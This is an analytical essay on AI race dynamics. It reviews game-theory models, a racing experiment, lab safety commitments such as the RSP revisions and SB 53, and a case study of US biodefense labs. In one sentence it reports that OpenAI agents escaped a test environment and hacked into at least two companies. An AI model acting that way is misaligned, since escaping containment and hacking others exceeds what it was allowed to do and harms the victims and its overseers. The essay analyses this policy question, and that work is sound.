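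Competition can also produce too little entry. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, show that firms may hold back to learn from a rival's experiments at the rival's expense. They also find that a race to the bottom is more likely when firms use similar technology. A newcomer that copies the leader's methods would therefore be more worrying than one like LawZero, which is trying a different approach.

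### When the size of the disaster stops mattering

People often assume that a big enough catastrophe would frighten companies into slowing down. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it may not if everyone suffers equally. Two players are deciding whether to deploy AGI, which costs I to deploy and is worth V to whoever deploys first. With probability π it is safe, and otherwise it costs each player D. If the loser gets nothing when the AGI is safe, the payoffs are:

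- Deploying first: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Letting the rival deploy: −(1 − π)D

The expected loss from catastrophe is the same in both cases, so it drops out of the comparison, and a player deploys whenever V is above I/π. Deployment is worth its full risk only if V is above (I + (1 − π)D)/π. With π = 0.8, I = 10 and D = 1,000, a player deploys when the prize is above 12.5, but deployment is worth the full risk only above 262.5. If D is ten times larger, the second threshold rises to 2,512.5 while the first stays at 12.5. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region".

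Tan then lets each player believe that its own AI is safer than its rival's, the belief behind much risk-motivated entry. This adds a "saviour premium" of D × (π_self − π_rival) to the value of going first, so a lab with this belief deploys sooner the more it fears catastrophe. If a lab thinks its own AI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 70% chance, the premium in the example is 100, ten times the cost of deploying. The lab would therefore deploy even if AGI had no commercial value.

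If the rival is about to deploy and is more careless, the lab is right that going first cuts the risk from 30% to 20%. But two labs can each believe this about the other, and then both deploy earlier and with less safety research than they otherwise would.

Tan suggests sharing the prize as one remedy. If the follower receives a share S of V, the threshold for deploying rises to I/((1 − 2S)π), and when S reaches one half there is no longer any reason to hurry. Sharing has much the same effect as lowering enmity in the 2013 model, because both make losing less frightening. A newcomer that bound itself to share what it won could in principle calm a race, while one that frightened its rivals would intensify it.

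### When two firms slow down by themselves

Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh reach a more hopeful result in *Racing to Ruin* (2026), which models two firms that can each permanently stop development. Continuing raises a firm's profits but exposes both firms to disaster. Once the danger grows faster than the profits, each firm would like to stop, provided the other stops too.

If each firm knows the other is rational and can see immediately when it stops, neither goes much further than this point. A firm left developing alone would gain nothing more by continuing, so it would stop. Either firm can therefore stop first and expect the other to follow. Geoffrey Irving has proposed a similar unilateral pause.

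The result depends on the two firms trusting each other and learning quickly when one stops. If that news arrives slowly enough, both may race until disaster is certain. The same can happen if each thinks the other is too likely to be a "crazy type" that never stops. Given how OpenAI and Anthropic began, trust between them was scarce from the start.

In a later model, from Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), the firms can slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a fraction g of the firms' top speed, and there is danger only when the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research. A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own AI improves and shrink at rate β as its rival's improves.

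Racing then gives the firms faster growth in exchange for a risk of disaster, λ, which is constant in the simplest version. If the rival would slow down too, slowing costs a firm (1 − g)(α − β) in growth. If the rival would keep racing, it costs (1 − g)α. This gives three cases:

- When λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race.
- When λ is between the two values, they may either race or keep pace with safety, depending on what each expects of the other.
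- When λ is above (1 − g)α, keeping pace is stable and endless racing is not.

Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profits by 40% a year, its rival's progress lowers them by 20%, and safety advances at half the top speed. The firms race if the risk of disaster is below 10% a year, may either race or slow down if it is between 10% and 20%, and have reason to slow down if it is above 20%. These thresholds are high, but they assume that the firms care only about losing their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that also cared about everyone else's losses would find it easier to slow down.

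Faster safety research lowers the thresholds. If safety advanced at three quarters of the top speed, they would fall to 5% and 10%, so a risk of 8% a year would no longer force the firms to race. This is probably the best argument in any of these models for a lab that does safety research and gives the results away. It would also apply to a research institute that never built a frontier model, if it had good enough access to other developers' models.

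Slowing down is harder when firms can see a rival's AI only after it is deployed, because a firm that cheats can race unnoticed until then. If cautious firms advance at half speed, six months of secret racing gives the cheat a lead worth three months of full-speed work. With the growth rates above and a discount rate of 30%, a risk of 11% a year is enough to sustain restraint only if the delay before rivals can see a firm's progress is below about six months. If the risk is 15% a year, firms could tolerate a delay of about three years.

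Delaying a release for safety, as Anthropic did with its Mythos models, lengthens this lag unless the lab tells others what it is holding back. Fudenberg and Koh therefore see value in embedded evaluators who report on models before deployment. In their analysis, firms can respond to what they learn, and the fear of a response restrains them. Armstrong and colleagues thought that information made races more dangerous, but in their model each team chooses its safety level only once.

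### Why Tan's racers cannot stop

Players share the harm from a disaster in both Tan's model and Fudenberg and Koh's models, so sharing it cannot be why Tan's players ignore it. When a player waits in Tan's model, the rival deploys anyway and waiting prevents nothing, but in Fudenberg and Koh's models a firm that slows down can lead its rival to slow down too, which makes disaster less likely.

A small change to Tan's model shows how much this matters. Let q be the chance that the rival also holds back if the player does. The threshold for deploying becomes (I + q(1 − π)D)/π. At q = 0 it is 12.5, as before. At q = 10% it triples to 37.5. At q = 100% it reaches 262.5, and the player deploys only if the gamble is worth its full risk.

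Adding a lab usually lowers q, the chance that every rival holds back, because one more party has to do so. If each rival has an independent 50% chance of holding back, going from one rival to two lowers q from 50% to 25%. A new lab that was certain to hold back would leave q unchanged. A new lab could raise q only by making the others more willing to hold back.

Tan's model also assumes that players who come second lose everything, whereas followers in Fudenberg and Koh's model keep earning and can catch up. So far AI has looked more like Fudenberg and Koh's model, with the lead changing often. Tan's assumptions would fit better if recursive self-improvement let one lab take a permanent lead.

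Timing could also matter. In a 2025 model for RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon studied two players deciding whether to accelerate. According to Tan, they found that restraint can be stable when the expected harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan attributes the difference to the fact that they modelled a choice made before the race, when a rival is not yet certain to accelerate. If so, a founder who wants to prevent a race has a better chance of doing so before joining it.

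### What people did in an experimental race

Theorists assume that players calculate well. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a simple race online. They recruited 471 participants, of whom 340 finished, and paired them as heads of competing technology companies.

In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe. Safe moved a player one step forward, and Unsafe moved a player one and a half. Two Safe choices earned each player 1 unit, and two Unsafe choices earned each 2. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, or the two split the 100 if they tied.

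Playing Unsafe also raised the chance that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback and lose everything. The loser faced no such risk. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Under the 90% maximum, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds would have a 45% chance of losing everything.

The researchers registered two predictions in advance, and neither came true. Participants were no more cautious when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. They seem to have been somewhat more reckless in the 10% version, which the researchers added later. *Humans Are More Diverse*, a follow-up by Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), reports that participants chose Unsafe 56% of the time on average in the first five rounds.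 The original study's main theoretical benchmark had predicted that they would choose Unsafe almost always at 10% and 60%, but only 1.9% of the time at 90%.

Looking for other explanations, Fernández Domingos and Han found that people copied their opponents. The odds of choosing Unsafe were roughly 1.8 to 2.4 times as high after the opponent did, depending on the statistical model. In their preplanned analysis, which allowed for differences between pairs, the odds were about 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

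The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe rose by about a third for each step they were behind (p = 0.048). But after choosing Unsafe themselves, players who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose it again. When rounds were not separated by the previous choices, there was no clear sign that trailing players were more likely to choose Unsafe. It seems that people sometimes abandon caution to catch up, but less consistently than they copy each other.

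If competitors copy each other, a cautious newcomer might make its rivals more careful, but a reckless move by any competitor could also spread. The experiment doesn't show which is more likely, because it had only two players, committed neither of them to caution, and penalised only the winner for a setback, whereas a shared catastrophe would harm the loser too.

Pham and colleagues ran a version with AI agents in place of people and up to five players. Adding competitors had no consistent effect, and results differed between language models. In a separate check, one model recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time, so these games are weak evidence of how companies behave.

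### When the models favour entry

In these models, the case for adding a cautious lab is clearest when it replaces another developer. If a careful lab absorbs the staff, money and chips of a careless one, the number of labs in the race stays the same and their average level of care rises. Anthropic's founding left OpenAI in the race, so it fits this case only if a less careful lab would otherwise have taken Anthropic's place.

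Even an entrant that adds to the number of racers can help if its rivals would not much mind losing to it. The early history is discouraging, since OpenAI grew out of fear that DeepMind would win. A lab with outside control over its technology, or a binding promise to share its gains, would have a better chance of reassuring others.

Joining a crowded race helps in Polborn's model but hurts in most of the others, so crowding is a poor reason to found a lab. Shared safety research is a better reason, as long as it speeds up safety more than the lab speeds up everything else. Fudenberg and Koh hold the firms' top speed fixed, so their model cannot show a new lab raising that speed, which is the harm critics of Anthropic worry about.

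A credible commitment to caution could make entry worthwhile even without these advantages, because it would slow the other labs down. But the commitment has to hold when a rival pulls ahead. If a lab believes it can do good only by leading, that is when it has the strongest reason to abandon caution. Rivals who know the lab believes this should expect it to speed up whenever they do.

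## Whether safety commitments held and whether rivals copied them

Companies founded out of fear of AI have made safety promises since 2014, so there is now a record to check. For the race to the top to work as Anthropic describes it, these companies must have kept promises that put them at a disadvantage, and other companies must have followed their example.

### Promises at DeepMind and OpenAI

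When Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, DeepMind's founders insisted on an ethics board to oversee how Google used their technology. Google never published the members' names. Walter Isaacson writes in his biography *Elon Musk* (2023) that the board met only once, at SpaceX, and that Musk thought it was a sham. The founders then spent years asking for a legal structure that would keep their most powerful systems out of Google's sole control. Google ended those talks in 2021, according to the Wall Street Journal. The founders had also made Google promise not to use DeepMind's work for military purposes. In February 2025 Google dropped its public pledge not to build AI for weapons, and DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis co-wrote the post explaining why.

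OpenAI's best-known promise, in the Charter it published in April 2018, is to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. The Charter gives a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. But OpenAI decides for itself which rivals count as safety-conscious and how close they are.

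Anthropic is the obvious candidate for the project that OpenAI's Charter promised to stop competing with and start assisting if it came close to building AGI first. Most insiders thought Anthropic was ahead in late 2025 and early 2026, but OpenAI kept competing with it. Axios reported that by September 2026 OpenAI's leaders were openly talking about the arrival of AGI, so it would be hard to argue that AGI was still too far off for the clause to apply. The two companies came closest to combining in November 2023, when OpenAI's board, having just dismissed Altman, approached Anthropic about a merger. The board was not acting under the Charter, and Anthropic declined.

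In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new team 20% of the computing power it had secured so far, over four years. The team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, was to work on how to control AI much smarter than people. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and had never given it anything close to 20%.

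Even if kept in full, the pledge would have been smaller than it sounded, because it covered only a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's computing power tripled every year, that fifth would be less than 7% of the total after one year and about 2% after two. OpenAI never published the figures outsiders would need to check whether it had kept the pledge.

### What Anthropic promised in 2023

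Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is much more detailed, and its versions are public. In version 1.0, which took effect on 19 September 2023, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Models at the time were ASL-2. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and keep running without human help.

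Anthropic committed to pause scaling, or delay deployment, "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with the safety procedures for a model's level. Scaling included better algorithms as well as more computing power. The procedure went like this:

1. Anthropic would test for the next level's dangerous capabilities every three months, and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that treats better training methods as if they were extra computing power. It aimed to set the tests so that they gave warning with a sixfold margin to spare.
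2. If a model failed a test and the next level's security measures were ready, Anthropic could switch them on and continue training.
3. If they were not ready, it would pause and investigate. It could resume after showing that the test had been too cautious and writing a better one. Otherwise it had to define the next level and put the security measures in place first.
4. If the model had already reached the next level, Anthropic would lock down its weights at once and consider deleting them.

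Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It could loosen its rules only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and only in consultation with governments. In a footnote, it said it would judge a model's danger as if other companies' language models did not exist, so that it could not use competitors as an excuse and join a race to the bottom.

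### How the pause commitment weakened

Version 2.0 widened the exception in October 2024. It allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the danger thresholds without equivalent protection, though Anthropic would then press the US government to act.

Two smaller changes came just before ASL-3 took effect. In 2023 Anthropic had promised to define its tests for ASL-4 before training any ASL-3 model. It dropped this promise in March 2025 because dangerous capabilities "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels", according to the change log in the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. On 14 May it decided that ASL-3 security did not need to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Eight days later it activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic gave a reason for each change, and the reasons may be good, but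 the timing is suspicious because both changes came within two months of the old requirements becoming harder to meet.

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was still "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 24 February 2026 and replaced that commitment with two lists. One contains safeguards that Anthropic plans to adopt whatever others do, and the other contains stricter safeguards that it recommends to the whole industry but "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic also began publishing nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models.

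Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. If one company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic admitted that this situation had not yet arisen. Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons in the announcement. Its test results were often too ambiguous to show whether a model had crossed a threshold, the US government had moved slowly on AI safety, and one company might be unable to provide some of the protection that the higher levels required. RAND, a research institute, had described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible".

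Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old rules also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. Two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was becoming harder to be confident that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work. Crossing it would have obliged Anthropic to make a formal case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. Version 3.0 replaced that threshold with a higher one.

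Anthropic still promises to respond to its competitors in three situations. Two of them involve "highly capable" models, which it defines for now as able to squeeze two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close, it will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
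- If every competitor at or near that level can make such an argument, Anthropic will delay until its own safety is at least as good as theirs.
- If a competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, it will make a serious effort to do so, but will not necessarily delay anything.

None of these covers a close race against a careless rival. Anthropic's founders feared that situation, and a promise to stop would be hardest to keep in it. In that situation, Anthropic has to publish its reasons for continuing. If those reasons depend heavily on rivals being dangerous anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that helps choose the directors, must approve.

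Williams and Freund, who work with the Centre for the Governance of AI, at first disliked the change and then warmed to it. They think being honest is better than retaining a promise nobody will follow, and they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. They also note that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place. Mowshowitz is harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, saying the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Both views seem right. The new policy may well be a better guide to what Anthropic will do, but someone who joined the company in 2024 because of the pause commitment cannot recover the time they spent there.

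Later revisions tightened some commitments and loosened others. In April 2026 Anthropic added that it remained free to pause in other circumstances, and it now says it would "strongly consider" doing so. It also let the trust demand outside reviews of its risk reports. In July it stopped promising to show the complete reports to all staff with ordinary clearance and instead promised to show them to at least 200 employees. It also decided that a dramatic speedup of research by AI would not cross its threshold for automated research if other sources of progress had slowed so much that overall progress was no faster.

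Anthropic's filters that block help with biological and chemical weapons were the least ambitious part of its policy and worked best. The company turned them on in May 2025 and has kept them on even though they annoy paying customers. It has never publicly had to act on its promise to stop training.

### Costly steps that the policy did not require

Anthropic's biggest known acts of restraint came in 2026, while it was dropping the pause commitment or afterwards. It held back the Mythos models for about four months. In November it announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). That is a serious sacrifice, since a typical model keeps first place on Epoch AI's index for about seven weeks. But Anthropic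 can continue the later stages of training on existing models in the meantime, and those stages have produced much of its recent progress.

OpenAI has made similar sacrifices. In 2019 it took nine months to release the full version of GPT-2. In July 2026 its agents escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two companies, which Altman said had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. OpenAI paused after an accident, while Anthropic announced its pause as a precaution, but the two companies behaved more alike than their reputations suggest.

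Written promises have therefore been a poor guide to restraint at both companies. This is mildly reassuring about their motives, but it gives rivals little to rely on. Embedded evaluators may be more useful because they can tell others whether a lab has really stopped.

The clearest test of whether rivals copy restraint came in early 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The Pentagon cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* reports that OpenAI announced a deal hours later to supply models for classified networks. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics thought its contract left plenty of room for surveillance. Anthropic kept its promise but lost significant business to its main rival. Its app rose to the top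 of Apple's download chart within days, so the incident supports the race-to-the-top argument's claim that consumers reward restraint but contradicts its claim that rivals will copy it.

### Who adopted similar frameworks, and why

Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have adopted safety frameworks like Anthropic's. The dates and rules for four of the most important developers are:

| Company | First framework | Gap | What happens if safeguards fall short |
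|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19 September 2023 | – | Pauses training until they catch up |
| OpenAI | 18 December 2023 | 3 months | Doesn't deploy models above "medium" remaining risk, or develop further those above "high" |
| Google DeepMind | 17 May 2024 | 8 months | May put deployment or development on hold |
| Meta | 3 February 2025 | 16 months | Withholds models at "high" risk and stops development at "critical" |

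All four frameworks name dangerous capabilities, test for them and link the results to safeguards. Google DeepMind's first version was the loosest because it allowed for a halt but did not require one. In its 2026 announcement, Anthropic wrote that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had both followed "within a few months". That is fair for OpenAI but generous for Google DeepMind, which took eight months.

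Governments were also asking developers for safety policies. Before its AI safety summit in November 2023, the British government asked leading developers to publish theirs and recommended "responsible capability scaling" among other practices. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks by the Paris summit of February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set themselves. Google DeepMind published its framework four days before the Seoul meeting. Of the 11 companies that followed Anthropic, seven published a framework or a draft in February 2025.

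The companies' publication dates cluster around a government deadline, which suggests that most of them published their policies because they had promised governments they would. If they had been copying Anthropic to attract recruits and customers, the dates should be more spread out. OpenAI is the most likely to have copied Anthropic directly, but it too had been preparing a policy for the British summit. Government pressure did not work on every company, since France's Mistral and China's Zhipu both signed in Seoul and missed the deadline. Zhipu went on to build GLM-5.3, the model that came close to Mythos.

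But Anthropic published its policy five weeks before Britain published its guidance, and a working example from a frontier lab must have made the government's request look reasonable. In 2023 Anthropic credited the idea for such policies to Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, the research group that became METR, along with government proposals already under way in Britain, the EU and the United States. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its reply to the British request, Anthropic thanked the government for advocating the approach and said it hoped that adoption across the industry would start a race to the top.

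Anthropic probably made the frameworks arrive sooner and in more detail, but it is much less likely that they exist only because of Anthropic. ARC Evals had already tested GPT-4 for OpenAI and could have offered its plan to OpenAI.

Biological safeguards are a better example of companies copying the substance of a policy. In July 2025, two months after Anthropic activated ASL-3, OpenAI classed its ChatGPT agent as "high" risk for biology and added comparable filters. OpenAI may have been following Anthropic, or its own framework may have triggered the decision because the two companies' models reached similar abilities at about the same time.

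### SB 53 and what it enforces

SB 53 made safety frameworks, previously voluntary, a legal requirement in California. Anthropic endorsed the bill three weeks before Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. Developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. They face fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York and the EU have adopted similar requirements.

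SB 53 may be the most durable result of the RSP, because a competitor can't escape the law by deciding that safety has become too expensive. But legislators copied the form of the policy and left out the hardest part, since the law neither requires any developer to pause nor sets a minimum standard of safety. A company has to follow its own framework, which gives a cautious company an incentive to promise less. It can also rewrite that framework, as long as it publishes the change and gives a reason.

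Anthropic wrote a separate, narrower document to comply with the law. Nathan Calvin included it in a list of two weaker safety rules, which Mowshowitz reproduced. Calvin complained that Anthropic was the first company to write such a document and that it contained no binding rules on models used inside the company, where much of the danger from automated research would arise. If Calvin is right, the voluntary promises are still stricter than those made to comply with the law.

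The law's threshold of 10²⁶ operations is another weakness. If Kaplan's figures include everything that counts under the law, most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 fall outside the law's definition of a frontier model, even though some of them were the most capable in the world.

Other labs have been slower to adopt Anthropic's positions on regulation than its written safety policies. In September 2026 the New York legislator Alex Bores pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, blames the whole industry, including Anthropic. He told Axios that the race might not have escalated if the companies had pushed to turn their voluntary promises into law.

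### Whether loosening spread too

Anthropic's pause commitment became conditional on its competitors in October 2024. In February 2025 Google DeepMind added that adopting its own protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but that it would announce the change first and keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's. Anthropic went further in February 2026 by moving its hardest requirements into a list of recommendations for everyone.

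The three leading labs appear to have loosened their promises in turn, each citing the others as the reason. Anthropic was the first to adopt the framework and the first of the three to add a broad exception for competitors. But the evidence that the others copied its exception is no better than the evidence that they copied its framework. All three faced the same competition and could have reached the same conclusion separately. If Anthropic gets credit for the spread of frameworks because it came first, it should also get some of the blame for the exceptions.

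Williams and Freund worried in March 2026 that other companies would use version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their commitments without adding anything in return. By the autumn the leading labs were at least discussing tighter limits, so it is too simple to say that commitments only weakened that year.

### The pacing proposals of 2026

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a coordinated way to pause AI development worldwide. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. They wrote that each company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Altman said OpenAI had helped with the wording.

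Fudenberg and Koh report that Hassabis joined Altman and Musk in voicing support for Amodei's September call for slower development. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that month that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at top speed for much longer. The heads of four rival companies therefore agreed in principle on slower development, but they had not agreed on what to limit.

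Pachocki suggested an answer in November. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that he proposed industry-wide limits with perplexity as a shared measure. Perplexity describes how uncertain a model is about the next piece of a text:

perplexity = e^loss, where loss is the average of −ln(p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next. A perplexity of 8 means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would be a floor that labs agree not to go below until they have shown adequate safeguards. OpenAI published its own models' losses as a first step.

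According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), Altman and Brockman proposed on 30 November that labs agree on how far AI may exceed human abilities, with safeguards required before each step up. On the same day Amodei published his second essay on pacing, which puts more weight on legislation. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei's five principles cover risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier in general.

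Kaplan replied to OpenAI on 4 December. He published Anthropic's losses too and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A limit on perplexity would also push labs towards reinforcement learning, which can make a model much more capable without improving its perplexity. Such a limit would have treated Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 as near equals, for example, despite their different abilities.

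Anthropic answered OpenAI's disclosure with its own within weeks, which is more favourable to Anthropic than Zarkesh's prediction that it would reflexively find a reasonable objection to whatever OpenAI suggested. Its objection isn't obviously self-serving either, since a company that gets so much of its progress from later training might do well under a limit that left later training alone. OpenAI set the example and Anthropic followed, as a race to the top is supposed to work, though with the roles reversed.

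But publishing a number is far easier than stopping a training run. By 5 December 2026 the labs had not announced a common limit, a shared measure or a way to check compliance. OpenAI's plan starts with an agreement among companies, while Amodei wants governments to bind everyone, and the US Treasury secretary had already said that America can't pause. A deal between two or three American labs would also leave out the Chinese developers a few months behind them. Anthropic plans to begin the delayed pretraining run for its next generation of models in January, so the labs have only a few weeks to agree on a limit before then.

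## How biodefense laboratories multiplied after the 2001 anthrax letters

American biodefense is an older case of people entering a field because they feared its dangers. Its biggest expansion followed a real attack, whereas the catastrophe that the AI companies' founders feared has not happened in about a decade of racing. After somebody posted anthrax spores to politicians and journalists in 2001, Congress multiplied spending on biodefense research, and federal agencies, states and universities built hundreds of laboratories for dangerous pathogens. Like OpenAI's founders, the builders responded to a danger by having more people work on the dangerous thing, but they were not trying to beat another laboratory, whereas OpenAI was trying to beat Google.

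### Why defenders hold the pathogens

US guidelines define four biosafety levels (BSL-1 to BSL-4), and high-containment laboratories are those built for level 3 or 4. BSL-3 is for pathogens that can spread through the air and cause serious or fatal disease, such as anthrax. BSL-3 laboratories control who enters, keep air flowing inwards and do not recirculate it. BSL-4 is for pathogens like the Ebola and Marburg viruses, which often kill and may have no vaccine or treatment. Staff there wear full-body suits with their own air supply or work through the gloves of sealed cabinets, and they shower on the way out.

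The biosafety level (BSL) depends on the task as well as the germ. The guidelines recommend BSL-2 for diagnosing anthrax but BSL-3 for making it airborne, according to *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009). The report is by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress.

Biodefense researchers make anthrax airborne to prepare for an attacker who might do the same. To test whether a vaccine protects against inhaled anthrax, they vaccinate animals, make them breathe live spores and count how many survive. They cannot ethically do this to people, so since 2002 US regulators have been willing to approve such vaccines and drugs based on animal studies. These tests require people who can grow and purify the spores and work out what dose kills, and an attacker would need much the same skills.

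GAO points out that a diagnostic laboratory might not need to hold the live pathogen, because it could use gene probes, chemical tests and killed samples. The argument that defence requires holding live pathogens is strong for testing vaccines and drugs but much weaker for recognising an attack.

### The letters and the search for their sender

The sender posted the letters in two batches, postmarked 18 September and 9 October 2001. The first went to news organisations and the second to Senators Tom Daschle and Patrick Leahy. Anthrax infected 22 people, 5 of whom died.

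In 2005 the FBI began to focus on one laboratory at the US Army's biodefense institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland, and in 2007 on Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had worked at the institute for 28 years. GAO reports that Ivins had helped develop an anthrax vaccine and was in charge of producing large quantities of spores for research. He had also analysed spores from the letters for the FBI, and in 2003 he shared the Defense Department's highest civilian award for his work on the vaccine. In August 2008, days after Ivins died by suicide, the FBI named him the sole culprit. The Justice Department closed the case on that basis in February 2010.

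No court ever tested the evidence, but the National Research Council, an arm of the US science academies, reviewed the laboratory part at the FBI's request. Investigators had found several unusual genetic variants among the spores in the letters, looked for them in more than 1,000 laboratory samples, and traced the matches to a flask that Ivins kept. In February 2011 the council concluded that the scientific results were consistent with the flask being the source but did not prove it, partly because the same variants might have arisen independently elsewhere. The council did not judge Ivins's guilt, and the FBI's case also relied on other evidence, such as his late hours in the laboratory before the mailings.

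Congress had raised the biodefense research budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to $1.5 billion by 2003, four years before the FBI focused on Ivins as the suspected sender of the letters. The fear of another attack was reasonable given what people knew, and a foreign terrorist might still have tried one. But if the FBI is right, the government enlarged its biodefense programme in response to an attack by someone who worked in it.

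### The case for building

The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of NIH that led the research, argued that the letters had exposed serious gaps in the country's ability to respond to a biological attack. *High-Containment Biosafety Laboratories* (Rhodes, 2007), testimony to Congress, reports that the gap NIAID stressed most was a shortage of high-containment space, the only place where researchers could safely develop vaccines and treatments. For most of the previous 50 years, the United States had only two sites with BSL-4 laboratories, one belonging to the Army and one to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

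An expert panel advised NIH to plan for more than laboratory buildings, and the resulting strategy also included basic research on microbes and the immune system and work on specific vaccines, drugs and tests. Supporters expected the laboratories to be useful even without another attack, because researchers could also use them to study new natural diseases. The 2003 outbreak of severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) made that argument more persuasive.

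In a 1998 survey by the Association of Public Health Laboratories, only 12 of the 38 states that replied had a public health laboratory at biosafety level 3 (BSL-3). States without one would have had to send dangerous samples elsewhere during an emergency.

The states' case seems stronger than NIAID's, because it was easier to establish whether a state could do the tests than how much research space the country lacked. NIAID identified the shortage of research space and also received much of the money to fix it. This doesn't show that NIAID was wrong, but an outside check would have been useful. It would also be useful when an AI company decides that safety requires it to grow.

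### What the figures count

The most quoted figures come from GAO, and they measure quite different things:

| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH biodefense research | $53 million, fiscal 2001 | About $1.7 billion, fiscal 2005 | Annual appropriations for one agency |
| Known BSL-4 laboratories | 5, before the attacks | 15, in 2007 | Laboratories operating, under construction or planned |
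| Operating BSL-4 laboratories | 5, in 2004 | 7, in 2009 | Laboratories registered with the CDC |
| BSL-3 laboratories registered with the CDC | 415, in 2004 | 1,362, in 2008 | Rooms or suites at sites registered to hold select agents |
| BSL-3 laboratories registered with the Department of Agriculture | 290, in 2004 | 281, in 2008 | The same, mainly for threats to animals and plants |
| State public health BSL-3 laboratories | 69, in 2001 | 139, in 2003 | Laboratories in the state system |
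| People with CDC approval to handle select agents | 8,335, in 2004 | 10,365, in 2008 | Scientists and support staff, including some at BSL-2 |

Select agents are pathogens and toxins that US law regulates because they could be used as weapons. The number of BSL-3 laboratories registered to work with them reached 1,495 in 2010, according to a count from the journal *Science* cited in GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2013).

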